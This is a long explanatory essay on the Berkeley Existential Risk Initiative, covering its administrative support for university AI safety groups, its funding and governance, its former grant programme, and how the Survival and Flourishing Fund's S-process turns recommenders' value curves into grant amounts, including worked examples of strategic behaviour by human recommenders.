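Research groups pay nothing for BERI's help. On an older home page, archived by NetAtlas, BERI said it spent money on a group in whatever way the group needed. In 2021 it offered to buy equipment, food and software, hire experts, and keep an Uber account so that researchers could travel easily. Donors generally have to give the money to BERI rather than the university, so BERI can do little about money already in a university account.

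A 2026 vacancy shows the scale of a typical request. Jaime Fernández Fisac's Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton wanted an assistant for research operations, publications and outreach. Elizabeth Cooper, BERI's executive director, advertised the post as ten hours a week for six months at $35 to $50 an hour, with BERI as the employer. The wages come to about $9,000 to $13,000, probably too little to justify a full university recruitment.

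### A charity for other people's paperwork

Andrew Critch incorporated BERI in February 2017. He has a doctorate in algebraic geometry from Berkeley and had worked as an algorithmic trader and as a research fellow at MIRI, according to MATS's *Andrew Critch*. In March 2017 BERI received its first $50,000, which Nick Beckstead had put together from the Long-Term Future Fund and other sources. Beckstead wrote in the fund's report that the reason for creating a new charity was that, outside any university, it could help several organisations and act faster than a university could. He expected to be able to check after a year or two how helpful BERI had been, but he left the fund in August 2018.

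BERI's early work was varied. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists an experimental programme of computing grants and a tool for converting Google documents into a common blog format. Critch wrote two blog posts in 2017 about what it means to deserve trust, and that October he applied the idea to BERI's plans for growth. Trust mattered because BERI was asking donors and professors to let it handle money and staff for research groups it didn't run. BERI also ran a grant programme, largely with Jaan Tallinn's money, but later discontinued it and concentrated on universities.

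### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

BERI's first major partner and main early beneficiary was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI works on AI systems that reliably act in people's interests. Critch, BERI's founder, is also a research scientist there.

BERI began by providing web development and help at events. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 for BERI to hire contractors and part-time employees for CHAI and pay its own core staff. Open Philanthropy suggested that BERI might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators.

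After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy then concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineers, and in January 2019 it recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire some. A later grant of $705,000 over two years paid for one year of machine-learning researchers on BERI's staff and two years of other support for CHAI. The three grants total $1.36 million, slightly more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave to all 34 projects in its April and August 2019 rounds.

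The case for engineers is that doctoral students tend to write code just good enough for one paper, so the next student who wants to compare a new method with the old one may have to start again. A professional engineer can build software that the whole group, and other groups, can keep using.

It is harder to establish which engineers these grants paid for. In September 2021, CHAI (2021) announced the departure of two research engineers, Steven Wang and Cody Wild, without naming their employer. The dates and job titles fit Open Philanthropy's grants, so BERI may well have employed them, but this is a guess.

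Both worked on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying examples of somebody doing it. Wang was the main developer of the original version of a software library for this kind of research (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, *imitation*, 2022). Others at CHAI later moved it to a different programming framework and added features. Adam Gleave, the former donor lottery winner, managed the project.

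Imitation learning usually needs many examples, which are expensive to collect. Researchers in other areas of machine learning had reduced the need for data through representation learning, which first trains a model to pick out useful features. In *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, Wild, Alex and Wang (2022) tested whether this would also work for imitation. In the settings they tried, existing methods for images added little to a simple, carefully tuned system trained on altered copies of the same images. They published their code so that others could repeat the tests or try new methods. A negative result like this can save other groups from pursuing the same idea, and careful engineering makes it easier to believe. But neither project was a breakthrough in safety, and CHAI's students might have built something similar without BERI, only later or less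 well.

### From Berkeley to fifteen countries

Sawyer Bernath became executive director in 2019 or 2020. His background was in manufacturing, and according to FAR.AI's *Sawyer Bernath*, he had been head of production at a robotics company. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 in general support, probably in January 2020, to help it find new partners.

In May 2020 BERI invited any university-affiliated group or researcher working on the long-term future to apply for its services. Until then it had worked with groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, two of the oldest research centres in the field. By 2022 it was also working with groups at Stanford and MIT. BERI reports that it had provided more than $1 million of support by May 2020, $4 million by May 2022 and $6 million by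 July 2023.

Some projects were small. One at Teesside University, in the north of England, ran for most of 2021 under a BERI collaboration fund and broadly aimed to explore research into existential risks from AI, according to the university's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*. Others were closer to the CHAI model. In November 2021 BERI advertised for a full-time engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer would build a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms, which let users of a machine-learning system set limits on its behaviour and keep the chance that it breaks them below a chosen level. The funding would last at least a year, which BERI thought was long enough to build the core of the library.

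BERI eventually separated its main collaborations from trial ones, which were smaller and went to a wider range of groups. Trials let BERI find out whether a professor would use its services before it committed much staff time. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant to enlarge BERI's 2024 cohort.

Open Philanthropy also supported particular groups through BERI. It gave $210,000 in March 2021 for stipends in a summer research programme at Stanford, and $713,000 in February 2024 for work on AI standards and risk-management frameworks. Its smaller grants included $59,400 for the InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley, $35,000 for Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, and $30,000 over three years for the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell set up after finishing his doctorate with CHAI.

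These sums are well below the size of Open Philanthropy's usual seed grants. The grants were probably easier to make through BERI, because Open Philanthropy already knew BERI and the recipients were established academics. The MIT grant suggests that BERI's network partly grew out of CHAI's, so an open application process may not have removed the advantage of personal connections.

### Budget and leadership

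BERI's 2023 tax filing, as Cause IQ summarises it, reports revenue of $7.27 million, spending of $6.95 million and 30 employees. It lists main collaborations at seven universities: Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, Princeton and Massachusetts Amherst.

Those figures include more than university work, because BERI was also the fiscal sponsor of MATS, a ten-week programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. BERI's accounts therefore included MATS's money and staff. MATS became an independent charity in 2024, according to its *Financial Transparency*, so comparing BERI's 2023 budget with later ones is a poor way to measure how its university work has changed.

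BERI has nevertheless grown. In 2026 Cooper reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and more than $8.26 million in grants for 2025, though she didn't specify whether BERI had received or paid out this money. BERI claims to have spent over $33 million on its programmes since 2017 and to have supported more than 550 people. The spending figure includes its discontinued grant programme, so only part of the money went on services for universities.

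Cooper was Bernath's deputy and succeeded him after he left the job in 2024. Bernath is still BERI's secretary and a board member. Cooper is already looking for a successor. In 2026 BERI advertised for a deputy director, at $110,000 to $150,000 a year, who should be able to run the organisation within one to two years. BERI expects the deputy to spend 35 per cent of the time directly supporting collaborations, through check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments and purchases, and another 40 per cent on finance, management and general administration. Cooper wrote that a larger organisation would divide the job among five or six people.

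This looks like a lot of groups for a small team. BERI went nearly two years without a blog post before 2026, and as of July 2025 its latest published annual report was for 2023. In March 2025 Cause IQ listed its California charity registration as delinquent, which bars a charity from operating or raising money in the state. Late paperwork often causes this, and BERI may have fixed it soon afterwards. But because BERI handles administration for other groups, it has less excuse than most charities for falling behind on its own.

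### A few large funders

According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page, BERI had received about $17 million by July 2022. More than $7 million came directly from Tallinn, more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes his money, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. About half the total therefore came from Tallinn. His $7 million may include roughly $5 million that he gave in December 2017 for BERI's grant programme. If so, the university work depended on him less than these figures suggest.

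BERI's funding since then is harder to trace. Cause IQ lists $4.8 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, equal to about 70 per cent of BERI's donations in 2023. But that foundation hosts donor-advised funds, including the one Open Philanthropy used, so the money could have come from one donor or several. BERI says in *Transparency* that it names donors only with their permission.

BERI's workers bear much of the risk that a funder will stop paying. The job at Princeton would continue after six months only if BERI raised more money, and the one at Amherst had similar terms. A university can sometimes move a valued employee to another grant or department, but this is harder for BERI when it has hired someone for a single laboratory. BERI also had to return all the money it had accepted from the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022,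 under a settlement whose outcome it announced in February 2024.

### Who is responsible for a BERI worker?

An engineer on BERI's payroll may spend every day in a university laboratory, taking instructions from a professor who doesn't work for BERI. BERI is responsible for the engineer's contract, pay and taxes but doesn't see most of the work, which the professor supervises.

California's AB 5 treats a worker as an employee unless the hirer can show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control. A contractor who takes daily instructions from a professor may not pass that test, and BERI could then be liable for misclassifying them. BERI expects its deputy director to learn these rules and to handle intellectual property and the laws of several countries. For example, if a BERI engineer writes software with a university's students, BERI and the university need to agree on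 who owns it. Publishing the code for anyone to use reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

It could also be unclear which institution should handle a complaint. BERI has a code of conduct for its employees and contractors, and people can report harassment anonymously to an outside mediator, but the procedure it describes covers misconduct by BERI's own representatives. If a professor mistreated a BERI engineer, the university would presumably have to investigate, although the engineer isn't on its staff.

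Universities have reasons to dislike this arrangement. They lose the share of a donation that they would normally take for overheads, and people they haven't vetted get access to their laboratories. Some of the rules that BERI gets around also exist for good reasons, such as fair recruitment. But BERI had main collaborations at seven well-known universities in 2023, which suggests that most administrators tolerate the arrangement. They may even welcome it, since BERI handles some small, awkward requests for them.

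### Would the research have been slower without it?

BERI aims to let research groups do things that are "difficult or impossible" through normal university channels. Its published figures mostly measure how much it spends and how many groups it helps, so they don't show whether it succeeds. BERI has also surveyed its collaborators, and two people who replied to its 2021 call on the EA Forum praised it warmly. But positive feedback from recipients is weak evidence of success, because even a slow service is better than nothing when it is free.

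BERI could learn more by recording how long each request takes, from the first email to the laptop's delivery or the engineer's first day, and asking the university how long it would have taken to handle the same request. This comparison would be easy for equipment but harder for staff. BERI could also use the groups it narrowly turned down for a trial programme as a comparison group, and see whether they hired more slowly or dropped projects.

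Faster administration speeds up research only if administration was holding it up. If a group gets its laptops a month early but still lacks a good idea, BERI has spared the professor some irritation but hasn't sped up the research. The case for providing engineers is stronger, because a group without one may never build its software.

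## BERI's grant programme and the founding of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) to handle paperwork for researchers, but within a year it was also making grants. In its application to Open Philanthropy for $403,890, *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* (2017), BERI offered researchers administrative, logistical and technical help and only "occasionally financial support". By the following spring, it had granted almost two and a half times the amount it had requested to a single organisation.

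### The first grants

BERI announced its grant programme on 25 September 2017, together with $100,000 each for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. In December Jaan Tallinn gave the programme about $5 million. This was about three-quarters of what the whole field of AI safety had spent in 2016, by AI Impacts' rough estimate. Timelines Wiki lists these grants up to April 2018:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose, where known |
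|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | – |
| September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | – |
| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | – |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | A conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Its end-of-year fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | – |
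| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help it buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | A symposium on AI and society |

The grants total $1,375,000, of which CFAR received $1 million. Critch had co-founded CFAR and worked at MIRI, so 87 per cent of the money went to organisations he had close ties to. BERI later described him as instrumental in making the grants that Tallinn paid for. Such ties were hard to avoid in such a small field, and Tallinn may have wanted to support these organisations anyway. But BERI had no publicly visible open application process for these grants, and it published much less about its reasons than the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2019.

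The venue was a large investment that depended on CFAR's workshops continuing. It could save CFAR rent for many years, but it couldn't easily cover salaries in a bad year. Only fifteen months later, the Long-Term Future Fund gave CFAR $150,000, partly to help it avoid layoffs.

BERI's experimental computing grants followed in December 2017, but Timelines Wiki gives no recipients or sums for them.

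### A competition for individuals

In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative invited individuals to apply for "Project Grants", with a deadline of 30 June and a budget of $750,000. People from any country could apply if they spoke English well enough. The grants could pay for a new project in someone's spare time, or let people cut their hours in an existing job to work on existential risk.

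A full-time grantee could receive up to $300,000 a year, of which at most $150,000 could be salary. Limits for part-time grantees were proportional, so someone working one day a week could receive up to $60,000, including at most $30,000 in salary. The budget would have funded two and a half people for a year at the maximum rate, or 25 people at $30,000 each, the median of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grants.

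A committee of at least three people, anonymous to applicants, was to rank the projects and fund them in order until the money ran out. Each member needed at least a year's experience of leadership, management or research at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21 per cent of the committee had to come from outside BERI, so a committee of three or four needed one outsider and a committee of five needed two. BERI staff could therefore hold a comfortable majority.

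BERI followed up on its grants more strictly than the Long-Term Future Fund did. It assigned an investigator to each project, and a grantee who didn't finish had to write a report on the difficulties they met and the lessons they learned. If BERI thought the person hadn't tried hard enough and hadn't learned much of value, it could ask for the money back.

One reader worried that the possibility of repayment would undo much of the good, because the grants' value lay in giving people enough financial security to try something ambitious, and grantees wouldn't feel secure if they feared having to return the money in six or twelve months. BERI replied that it expected several projects to fail, that it would very rarely ask for money back, and that nervous grantees could arrange monthly check-ins or agree in advance on what counted as a strong effort. This was a sensible answer, though a written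 definition of "strong effort" for everyone would have helped applicants who were too nervous to ask.

The rules also required grantees who wanted to reduce their hours at another job to get that employer's written agreement, and limited all their jobs together to 50 hours a week. If the employer was a charity or university, BERI gave up any claim to the intellectual property, which removed one thing to negotiate. It couldn't do this for companies.

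BERI ran the competition that autumn using Tallinn's money. The BERI funding that Jacob L. already had for his forecasting platform in 2019 may have come from this round.

### Trust and oversight

Critch had thought about the ethics of handling other people's money before BERI had much of it. His first blog post on deserving trust, in February 2017, used a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A player can take two boxes or only the second. The first always contains $1,000, and the second contains $1 million only if a very reliable predictor expected the player to leave the first. In one version the boxes are transparent, so a player who sees the million seems to have no reason to leave the extra $1,000. But the predictor would rarely have put the million there for someone who would take both boxes.

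A donor judges a grantmaker's character before giving and can't take the gift back afterwards. A grantmaker that would then spend the money carelessly didn't deserve to receive it, even if nobody finds out. In May Critch published a second post, subtitled "It's not about reputation". He wanted to know for himself that he and his colleagues were "deserving of the implicit trust of the societies and institutions" that had given them power. His October post on BERI's growth also covered oversight and responsiveness.

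This is a good personal standard, but donors and applicants can't check whether someone meets it, so they need rules and people who can enforce them. In January 2018 BERI's leaders incorporated a separate charity, the BERI Support Fund. Timelines Wiki records that it created more oversight of grantmaking, but the entry includes a bracketed "how?"

The Support Fund's 2018 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, partly answers this. The fund was a "Type I supporting organization", a charity that supports another charity and is controlled by it. Its stated purpose ruled out control by a donor, and its directors had to sign a yearly statement about their financial interests and family ties. But Critch was both president of the Support Fund and head of BERI, which did most of the fund's administration. None of the three directors reported spending more than half an hour a week on the fund.

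These rules protected the money from a donor who wanted to steer it but did little to check BERI's own leaders. The arrangement may also have had a tax reason. An American charity that depends on one large donor can lose its public charity status, but a supporting organisation doesn't have to pass the usual test of broad public support.

In 2018 the Support Fund received a single large gift, property worth about $1.53 million, and sold it at a small loss. It began investigating some grants but didn't complete any, so it finished the year with about $1.51 million.

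### Why BERI gave up grantmaking

In August 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Milan Griffes, 2019) reported that BERI would stop helping Tallinn make grants to charities and hand the work to one or more separate teams. Critch would oversee the change and probably continue advising Tallinn. BERI would still administer grants to individuals within its collaborations, and it hadn't decided whether to seek Tallinn's money for another open competition.

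BERI gave no reason in the notice, but there were good ones. BERI needed donations for its own services, so it was competing for Tallinn's money while helping him give it away. In the second round of 2020, after the split, Tallinn gave BERI $247,000 through the new fund's process. If BERI's staff had still been running that process, they would have been judging their own application. Someone at BERI later wrote that, for this reason, taking part in the fund's evaluations would have been a major conflict of interest.

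The two kinds of work also conflict. A professor who relies on BERI to hire an engineer should be able to tell BERI that the project is going badly, but that is harder if the same people will decide on the professor's next grant.

The new organisation was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the money reached its first grantees in these steps:

1. Tallinn donated to BERI's programme of grants for organisations.
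2. In 2019 that programme gave about $2 million to start the new fund.
3. The fund kept its money in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.
4. The fund's advisers recommended grants from the account to registered charities.

The fund was formally separate from BERI, but their people overlapped. The fund's two advisers were Critch, who still sat on BERI's board, and Eric Rogstad, a former board member. Outsiders continued to confuse the two organisations, and one writer had to correct a claim that BERI's board ran the fund.

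Grants recommended from the account came to $1.8 million in 2019 and nearly $1.1 million in 2020. Together they exceeded its opening balance, so somebody probably added money to it. The account wasn't listed as a source for the first round of 2021, when Tallinn and another funder, Jed McCaleb, provided the money directly.

### A family of similar names

The fund could pay only charities, largely because paying individuals was legally complicated. When it opened its second round in 2019, someone helping to distribute the money explained in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until* that applicants had to belong to a charity, start one, or find one to sponsor them. Critch thought university researchers could apply, since American universities usually count as charities.

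This left out many of the people BERI's individual competition had served. Two sister bodies took on the work the fund couldn't do or didn't want to do:

| Body | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grants to existing charities, including projects that a charity sponsors |
| Survival and Flourishing Projects | Smaller grants and service contracts for projects without an institutional home |
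| Survival and Flourishing Corp | The software that the fund uses to evaluate grants, and the handling of some of its grants |

A service contract pays for a defined piece of work, so it can go to a person who isn't a charity. The EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing* page describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Survival and Flourishing Projects as sharing a mission and leadership without being formally related.

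The corporation has a public purpose, and Critch was once its chief executive. It hires the engineers who maintain the evaluation software, which replaced a spreadsheet. In 2024 it advertised for an engineer at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, about as much as ten typical grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019. That is a high salary, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund was distributing many millions of dollars a year by 2024.

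### The first two rounds

The fund made its first six grants, worth $880,000, in the third quarter of 2019. In the fourth quarter, six recommenders advised two funders, Tallinn and the fund's own account. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names Critch, Rogstad, Habryka, Alex Flint and Alex Zhu as five of the recommenders. They used a spreadsheet that was still under development, and the funders could adjust the results by hand. The table lists grants in thousands of dollars.

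| Recipient | Third quarter | Fourth quarter, fund's account | Fourth quarter, Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 280 | 40 | 70 |
| CFAR | 110 | 150 | 50 |
| Longevity Research Institute | – | 160 | 140 |
| LessWrong 2.0 | 260 | – | – |
| Ought | – | 100 | 150 |
| Median Group | – | 50 | 120 |
| Topos Institute | – | – | 150 |
| ALLFED | – | 10 | 130 |
| Future of Life Institute | 130 | – | – |
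| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| AI Impacts | – | 70 | 30 |
| OAK (Optimizing Awakening and Kindness) | – | 100 | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 60 | 30 | – |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | – | – | 80 |
| Charter Cities Institute | – | 60 | – |
| Modeling Cooperation | – | 50 | – |
| The Future Society | – | – | 50 |
| Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub | – | – | 50 |
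| Earth Law Center | – | 30 | – |
| Conference on AI, Ethics and Society | – | 20 | 10 |
| Laboratory for Social Minds | – | – | 20 |
| Jason Crawford | – | – | 20 |
| Total | 880 | 920 | 1,090 |

The two rounds gave 22 recipients $2.89 million, or about $131,000 each, compared with about $38,000 per project in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 rounds. The new fund was therefore mostly helping organisations that already had staff, as BERI had.

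The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported a broader range of causes than BERI. About a quarter of its fourth-quarter funding went to causes with little direct connection to preventing a catastrophe, such as research on ageing, meditation, new cities with their own laws, and the history of technological progress. The Longevity Research Institute received the largest total that quarter, $300,000. These grants fit a mission that includes flourishing, but they might have surprised a donor who cared only about extinction.

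The two funders often gave different amounts to the same organisation, even though nearly all the money had originally come from Tallinn. ALLFED got $10,000 from the fund's account and $130,000 from Tallinn. OAK got $100,000, all from the account, and the Topos Institute got $150,000, all from Tallinn. Each funder had set its own preferences in the spreadsheet and could trust some recommenders more than others.

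Despite the charities-only rule, people and projects that were not charities could receive grants through a sponsor. Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, received his $20,000 through the Mercatus Center, and MIRI accepted the money for AI Impacts. In the next round Griffes, who had shared BERI's handover notice, received $30,000 through Johns Hopkins University for a master's degree.

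CFAR was the legal recipient of 42 per cent of the third-quarter money because it accepted LessWrong's grant as well as its own. It received another $200,000 in the fourth quarter, when the recommenders included Critch, its co-founder, and Habryka, who was technically its employee. The announcement contains no rule about conflicts of interest. Any recommender could veto a grant, as any manager of the Long-Term Future Fund could, but a recommender's veto only kept the grant off the round's official list, and a funder could still pay it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to eventually publish every grant from its own account, but made no such promise about Tallinn's grants.

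## The S-process: turning several evaluators' judgments into grant amounts

In the S-process, each recommender gives a numerical estimate of what extra money would achieve at each applicant. A program uses these estimates to work out what the recommenders would fund with a given sum, and the funder decides how much money to send through each recommender. The recommenders don't have to agree, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had to settle on one list of grants, and any of them could block an item.

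Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka designed the S-process, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The "S" stands for "simulation", which here means trying out many ways of dividing the money before paying any of it out. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists twelve rounds from late 2019 to 2025.

### The numbers people enter

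The method rests on the marginal value function, a curve that gives the value an evaluator places on the next dollar to an organisation, given what it already has. Write v(i, j, x) for the value that recommender i places on the next dollar to applicant j when j already has x dollars. The recommender sets this curve with three numbers:

- a, the value of the first dollar;
- L, the last dollar that would be of any use;
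- the curvature, meaning how far the line between those two points bends.

If the recommender leaves the line straight, then v(i, j, x) = a × (1 − x/L) up to L, and zero after that. With a = 10 and L = $200,000, the first dollar is worth 10, the 100,000th is worth 5 and the 200,000th is worth nothing. A recommender who thinks the applicant would use nearly all of the money well can bend the line outwards, so that the value stays high until x is close to L and then drops. The software doesn't allow a curve to rise.

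One choice is an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stands for keeping the money for a later round. If a recommender thinks a dollar held back is worth 3, the program won't spend that recommender's money on anything worth less than 3.

The funder sets the same three parameters for each recommender. For example, a funder who highly trusts one recommender but doesn't want that person to direct more than $2 million sets a high first value and puts the last useful dollar at $2 million.

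### How the program places the money

1. The program divides the funder's money among the recommenders in steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender whose next dollar is worth the most on the funder's curves, and the steps add up to a budget for each recommender.
2. The recommenders take turns. On recommender i's turn, the program looks up x(j), the total that everyone has so far placed on each applicant j. It puts $1,000 of i's budget on the applicant for which v(i, j, x(j)) is highest.
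3. It adds the $1,000 to that applicant's total and moves on to the next recommender.
4. It stops when the budgets run out. Money on hold goes back to the funder.

The running total can start above zero. In the second half of 2023, Tallinn was also the largest funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate round with its own recommenders and many of the same applicants. The organisers decided the Lightspeed amounts first and entered them into the S-process so that the two rounds wouldn't accidentally fund the same thing twice (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

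Because the curves never rise, a single recommender who puts each $1,000 into the best remaining option gets the best overall allocation by their own estimates. With several recommenders, each one's choices depend on what the others have already allocated.

### A worked example

Suppose charities X, Y and Z have applied, and recommenders A and B have $150,000 each. A values the first dollar to X at 10 and to Y at 6, and sees no value in Z. B values the first dollar to X at 4 and to Z at 8, and sees no value in Y. Every curve falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000.

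On the first turn A's money goes to X and B's goes to Z. This continues until X has $80,000. At that point A values the next dollar to X at 10 × (1 − 80/200) = 6, the same as the first dollar to Y. From then on A splits the money so that the two values stay equal. A ends up giving about $106,000 to X and $44,000 to Y, and values the next dollar to either at about 4.7.

B keeps paying for Z. After $150,000, the next dollar to Z is worth 8 × (1 − 150/200) = 2 to B, while the next dollar to X, which A has already largely funded, is worth just under 1.9. So B gives X nothing, though a slightly larger budget would have changed that.

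The table compares this result with three variations, in thousands of dollars.

| Case | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have $150,000 each | 106 | 44 | 150 |
| The funder moves $50,000 from B to A | 125 | 75 | 100 |
| A has a conflict of interest and can't fund X | 33 | 150 | 117 |
| One evaluator with the average of A's and B's values has $300,000 | 141 | 62 | 97 |

Z gets much more money with two recommenders than with one averaged evaluator. Averaging in A's indifference halves the first-dollar value of Z from 8 to 4, while X, which both recommenders value, starts at 7. In the S-process, A's indifference doesn't reduce Z's funding, because B has a separate budget. B can also give nothing to X, because A's money has already lowered the value of another dollar to X below the value B assigns to a dollar for Z.

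### A round from the inside

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, was one of six recommenders in the second round of 2021. He described how it went:

1. Tallinn drew up a list of people he thought would be good recommenders and asked whether they were interested. He chose the final six partly by rules of thumb, such as wanting a variety of views and a mix of old and new participants, and partly at random.
2. The recommenders looked through the applications and declared their conflicts of interest. At the first meeting they voted on each conflict. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't fund it or join the rest of the discussion.
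3. They agreed on who would look into which organisations, and everyone entered a first set of curves.
4. They read, talked to applicants and to each other, and kept revising their numbers.
5. At a second meeting, an optional extra one and a third, they discussed the applicants on which a conversation seemed most likely to be useful.
6. The organisers locked the numbers at the end of the third meeting.
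7. The funders decided how much money each recommender would direct. The recommender with the most got about twice as much as the one with the least, or three times as much if money on hold counts.

The software helps pick the topics in step 5. It lists the applicants that recommenders disagree about most and charts how money flows from the funder through each recommender to the organisations. In 2023 the recommenders decided what to discuss first by approval voting, in which each person can back any number of topics.

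By the third meeting the recommenders could see roughly what each change in their numbers would do to the grants. Mowshowitz found it hard to decide how much to follow his own view of the world and how much to guess what Tallinn, whose money it was, would want. He reported that usually one person investigated an organisation, and not for many hours, and that some applicants weren't investigated at all, so recommenders relied on impressions they already had. The numbers used in the exact arithmetic are often quick guesses.

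### One enthusiast is enough

An applicant gets money if at least one recommender with a budget values the first dollar given to it more than the last dollar that recommender would otherwise spend. Other recommenders can affect this only by persuading that person or by changing what is left to fund through their own spending. The fund's announcements describe this as intentional. The system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

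This also makes it easier to spend a large sum. Mowshowitz thought any one of the six recommenders, given the whole $9.6 million, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each had a different list of things worth funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) recommends $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own laws. All of the money came through one three-person panel, so at least one of its members must have wanted to fund the grant. The two asterisks beside the institute's name mean that two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 rules, either of them could have stopped it.

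### No common scale

Recommenders don't need to agree on what a "10" means, which would be difficult when one thinks in lives saved and another in research progress. If B multiplied all of B's numbers by a hundred, B's order of preference at each step would stay the same, and so would every grant.

But the program can't tell whether B cares about Z more than A cares about X. Mowshowitz thought this was the main reason no formula can properly weigh one recommender's enthusiasm against another's objections. He also noticed that nobody entered values that differed by factors of ten or a hundred, though he thought honest estimates of impact would differ that much. Recommenders mostly ranked the applicants and spaced their values fairly evenly, which changes the grants. If A thought X was a hundred times as valuable as Y and entered 100 and 1, A's whole $150,000 would go to X. By entering 10 and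 6, A gives 29 per cent of the money to Y.

### Standing aside

A recommender who has a conflict of interest with an applicant can't fund it, but the other recommenders still can. In the example, if B had to stand aside on X, nothing would change, because B wasn't going to fund X.

When a recommender stands aside because of a conflict of interest, the charity can lose a lot of money unless another recommender is nearly as keen on it. If A, the charity's main supporter, has the conflict, X's grant drops from $106,000 to $33,000. Mowshowitz had to stand aside on Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and believed this cost it a decent amount of money. Standing aside is still better than letting people fund their friends, but in a small field the person who knows an organisation best often can't fund it, so the process probably gives too little to some applicants with close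 ties to the recommenders.

### The funder goes last

The recommenders finish before the funder has committed anything. In a conversation that Austin Chen, of the charity Manifund, published in 2026, Habryka explained that this lets the funder move a slider to see which grants another million dollars would pay for. The funder can also give less than planned or pull out if the recommenders have reasoned badly.

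Habryka thought this was the method's main attraction for rich people who don't know whom to trust. Someone who sets up a foundation has to hire staff and hand over the money before finding out how well they spend it. He thought the fund had explained the mathematics reasonably well but the benefit to donors badly. Even Chen, who had applied to the fund and works on funding systems, hadn't known how the process worked.

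Funders who use the same recommenders can get different results, as they did in 2019. In the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that the Future of Life Institute give $365,000 to The Future Society, an AI policy group, and that Tallinn give it $11,000.

Funders don't have to follow the result. They may make grants the process didn't recommend, and can talk to the recommenders outside the meetings. The S-process is therefore a way of advising one or more rich people, and its safeguards depend on how much they heed it.

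### Leaving a favourite for someone else

A recommender can gain by hiding enthusiasm. Suppose A and B both value X at 10. A also values Y at 6, B values Z at 6, and neither places any value on the other's pick. Each has $150,000, and the curves again fall to zero at $200,000. The table gives the grants in thousands of dollars. The last two columns give the total true value each recommender places on all the dollars spent, in thousands.

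| What they enter for X | X | Y | Z | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter 10 | 131 | 85 | 85 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| A enters 0, B enters 10 | 106 | 150 | 44 | 1,343 | 1,014 |
| Both enter 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 563 | 563 |

A can pretend not to care about X, leave B to pay for it, and spend everything on Y. A then gains about 5 per cent and B loses about 21 per cent. If both pretend, the charity they agree is best gets nothing, and both are far worse off. This is a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does.

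Habryka told Chen that this was one reason for the funder to go last. The funder can read the notes, look for anyone who has ranked an organisation strangely low, and cut that person's budget. Recommenders also don't know their budgets when they enter their numbers. If A enters zero for X and the funder then cuts B's budget, X may get very little. Recommenders who want good results across a range of possible budgets therefore have a reason to be honest.

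These defences should work against someone who praises X in a meeting and then gives it a zero. They would be much weaker if A entered 7 instead of 10, because 7 could be A's real opinion.

Mowshowitz thought everyone in his round acted fairly. He saw plenty of chances to act strategically, and was most tempted when someone else was about to fund a project he considered harmful, but he decided to trust the process. Recommenders who behaved badly also risked losing some of their budget and not being invited back. His account is encouraging, though a recommender who dishonestly adjusted a few numbers would have been hard to catch.

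He suggested first funding any organisation that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money. In the example, the funder would pay for X before the turns began, so neither A nor B would have to give up money meant for a favourite to support X.

### Why it pays to ask for more

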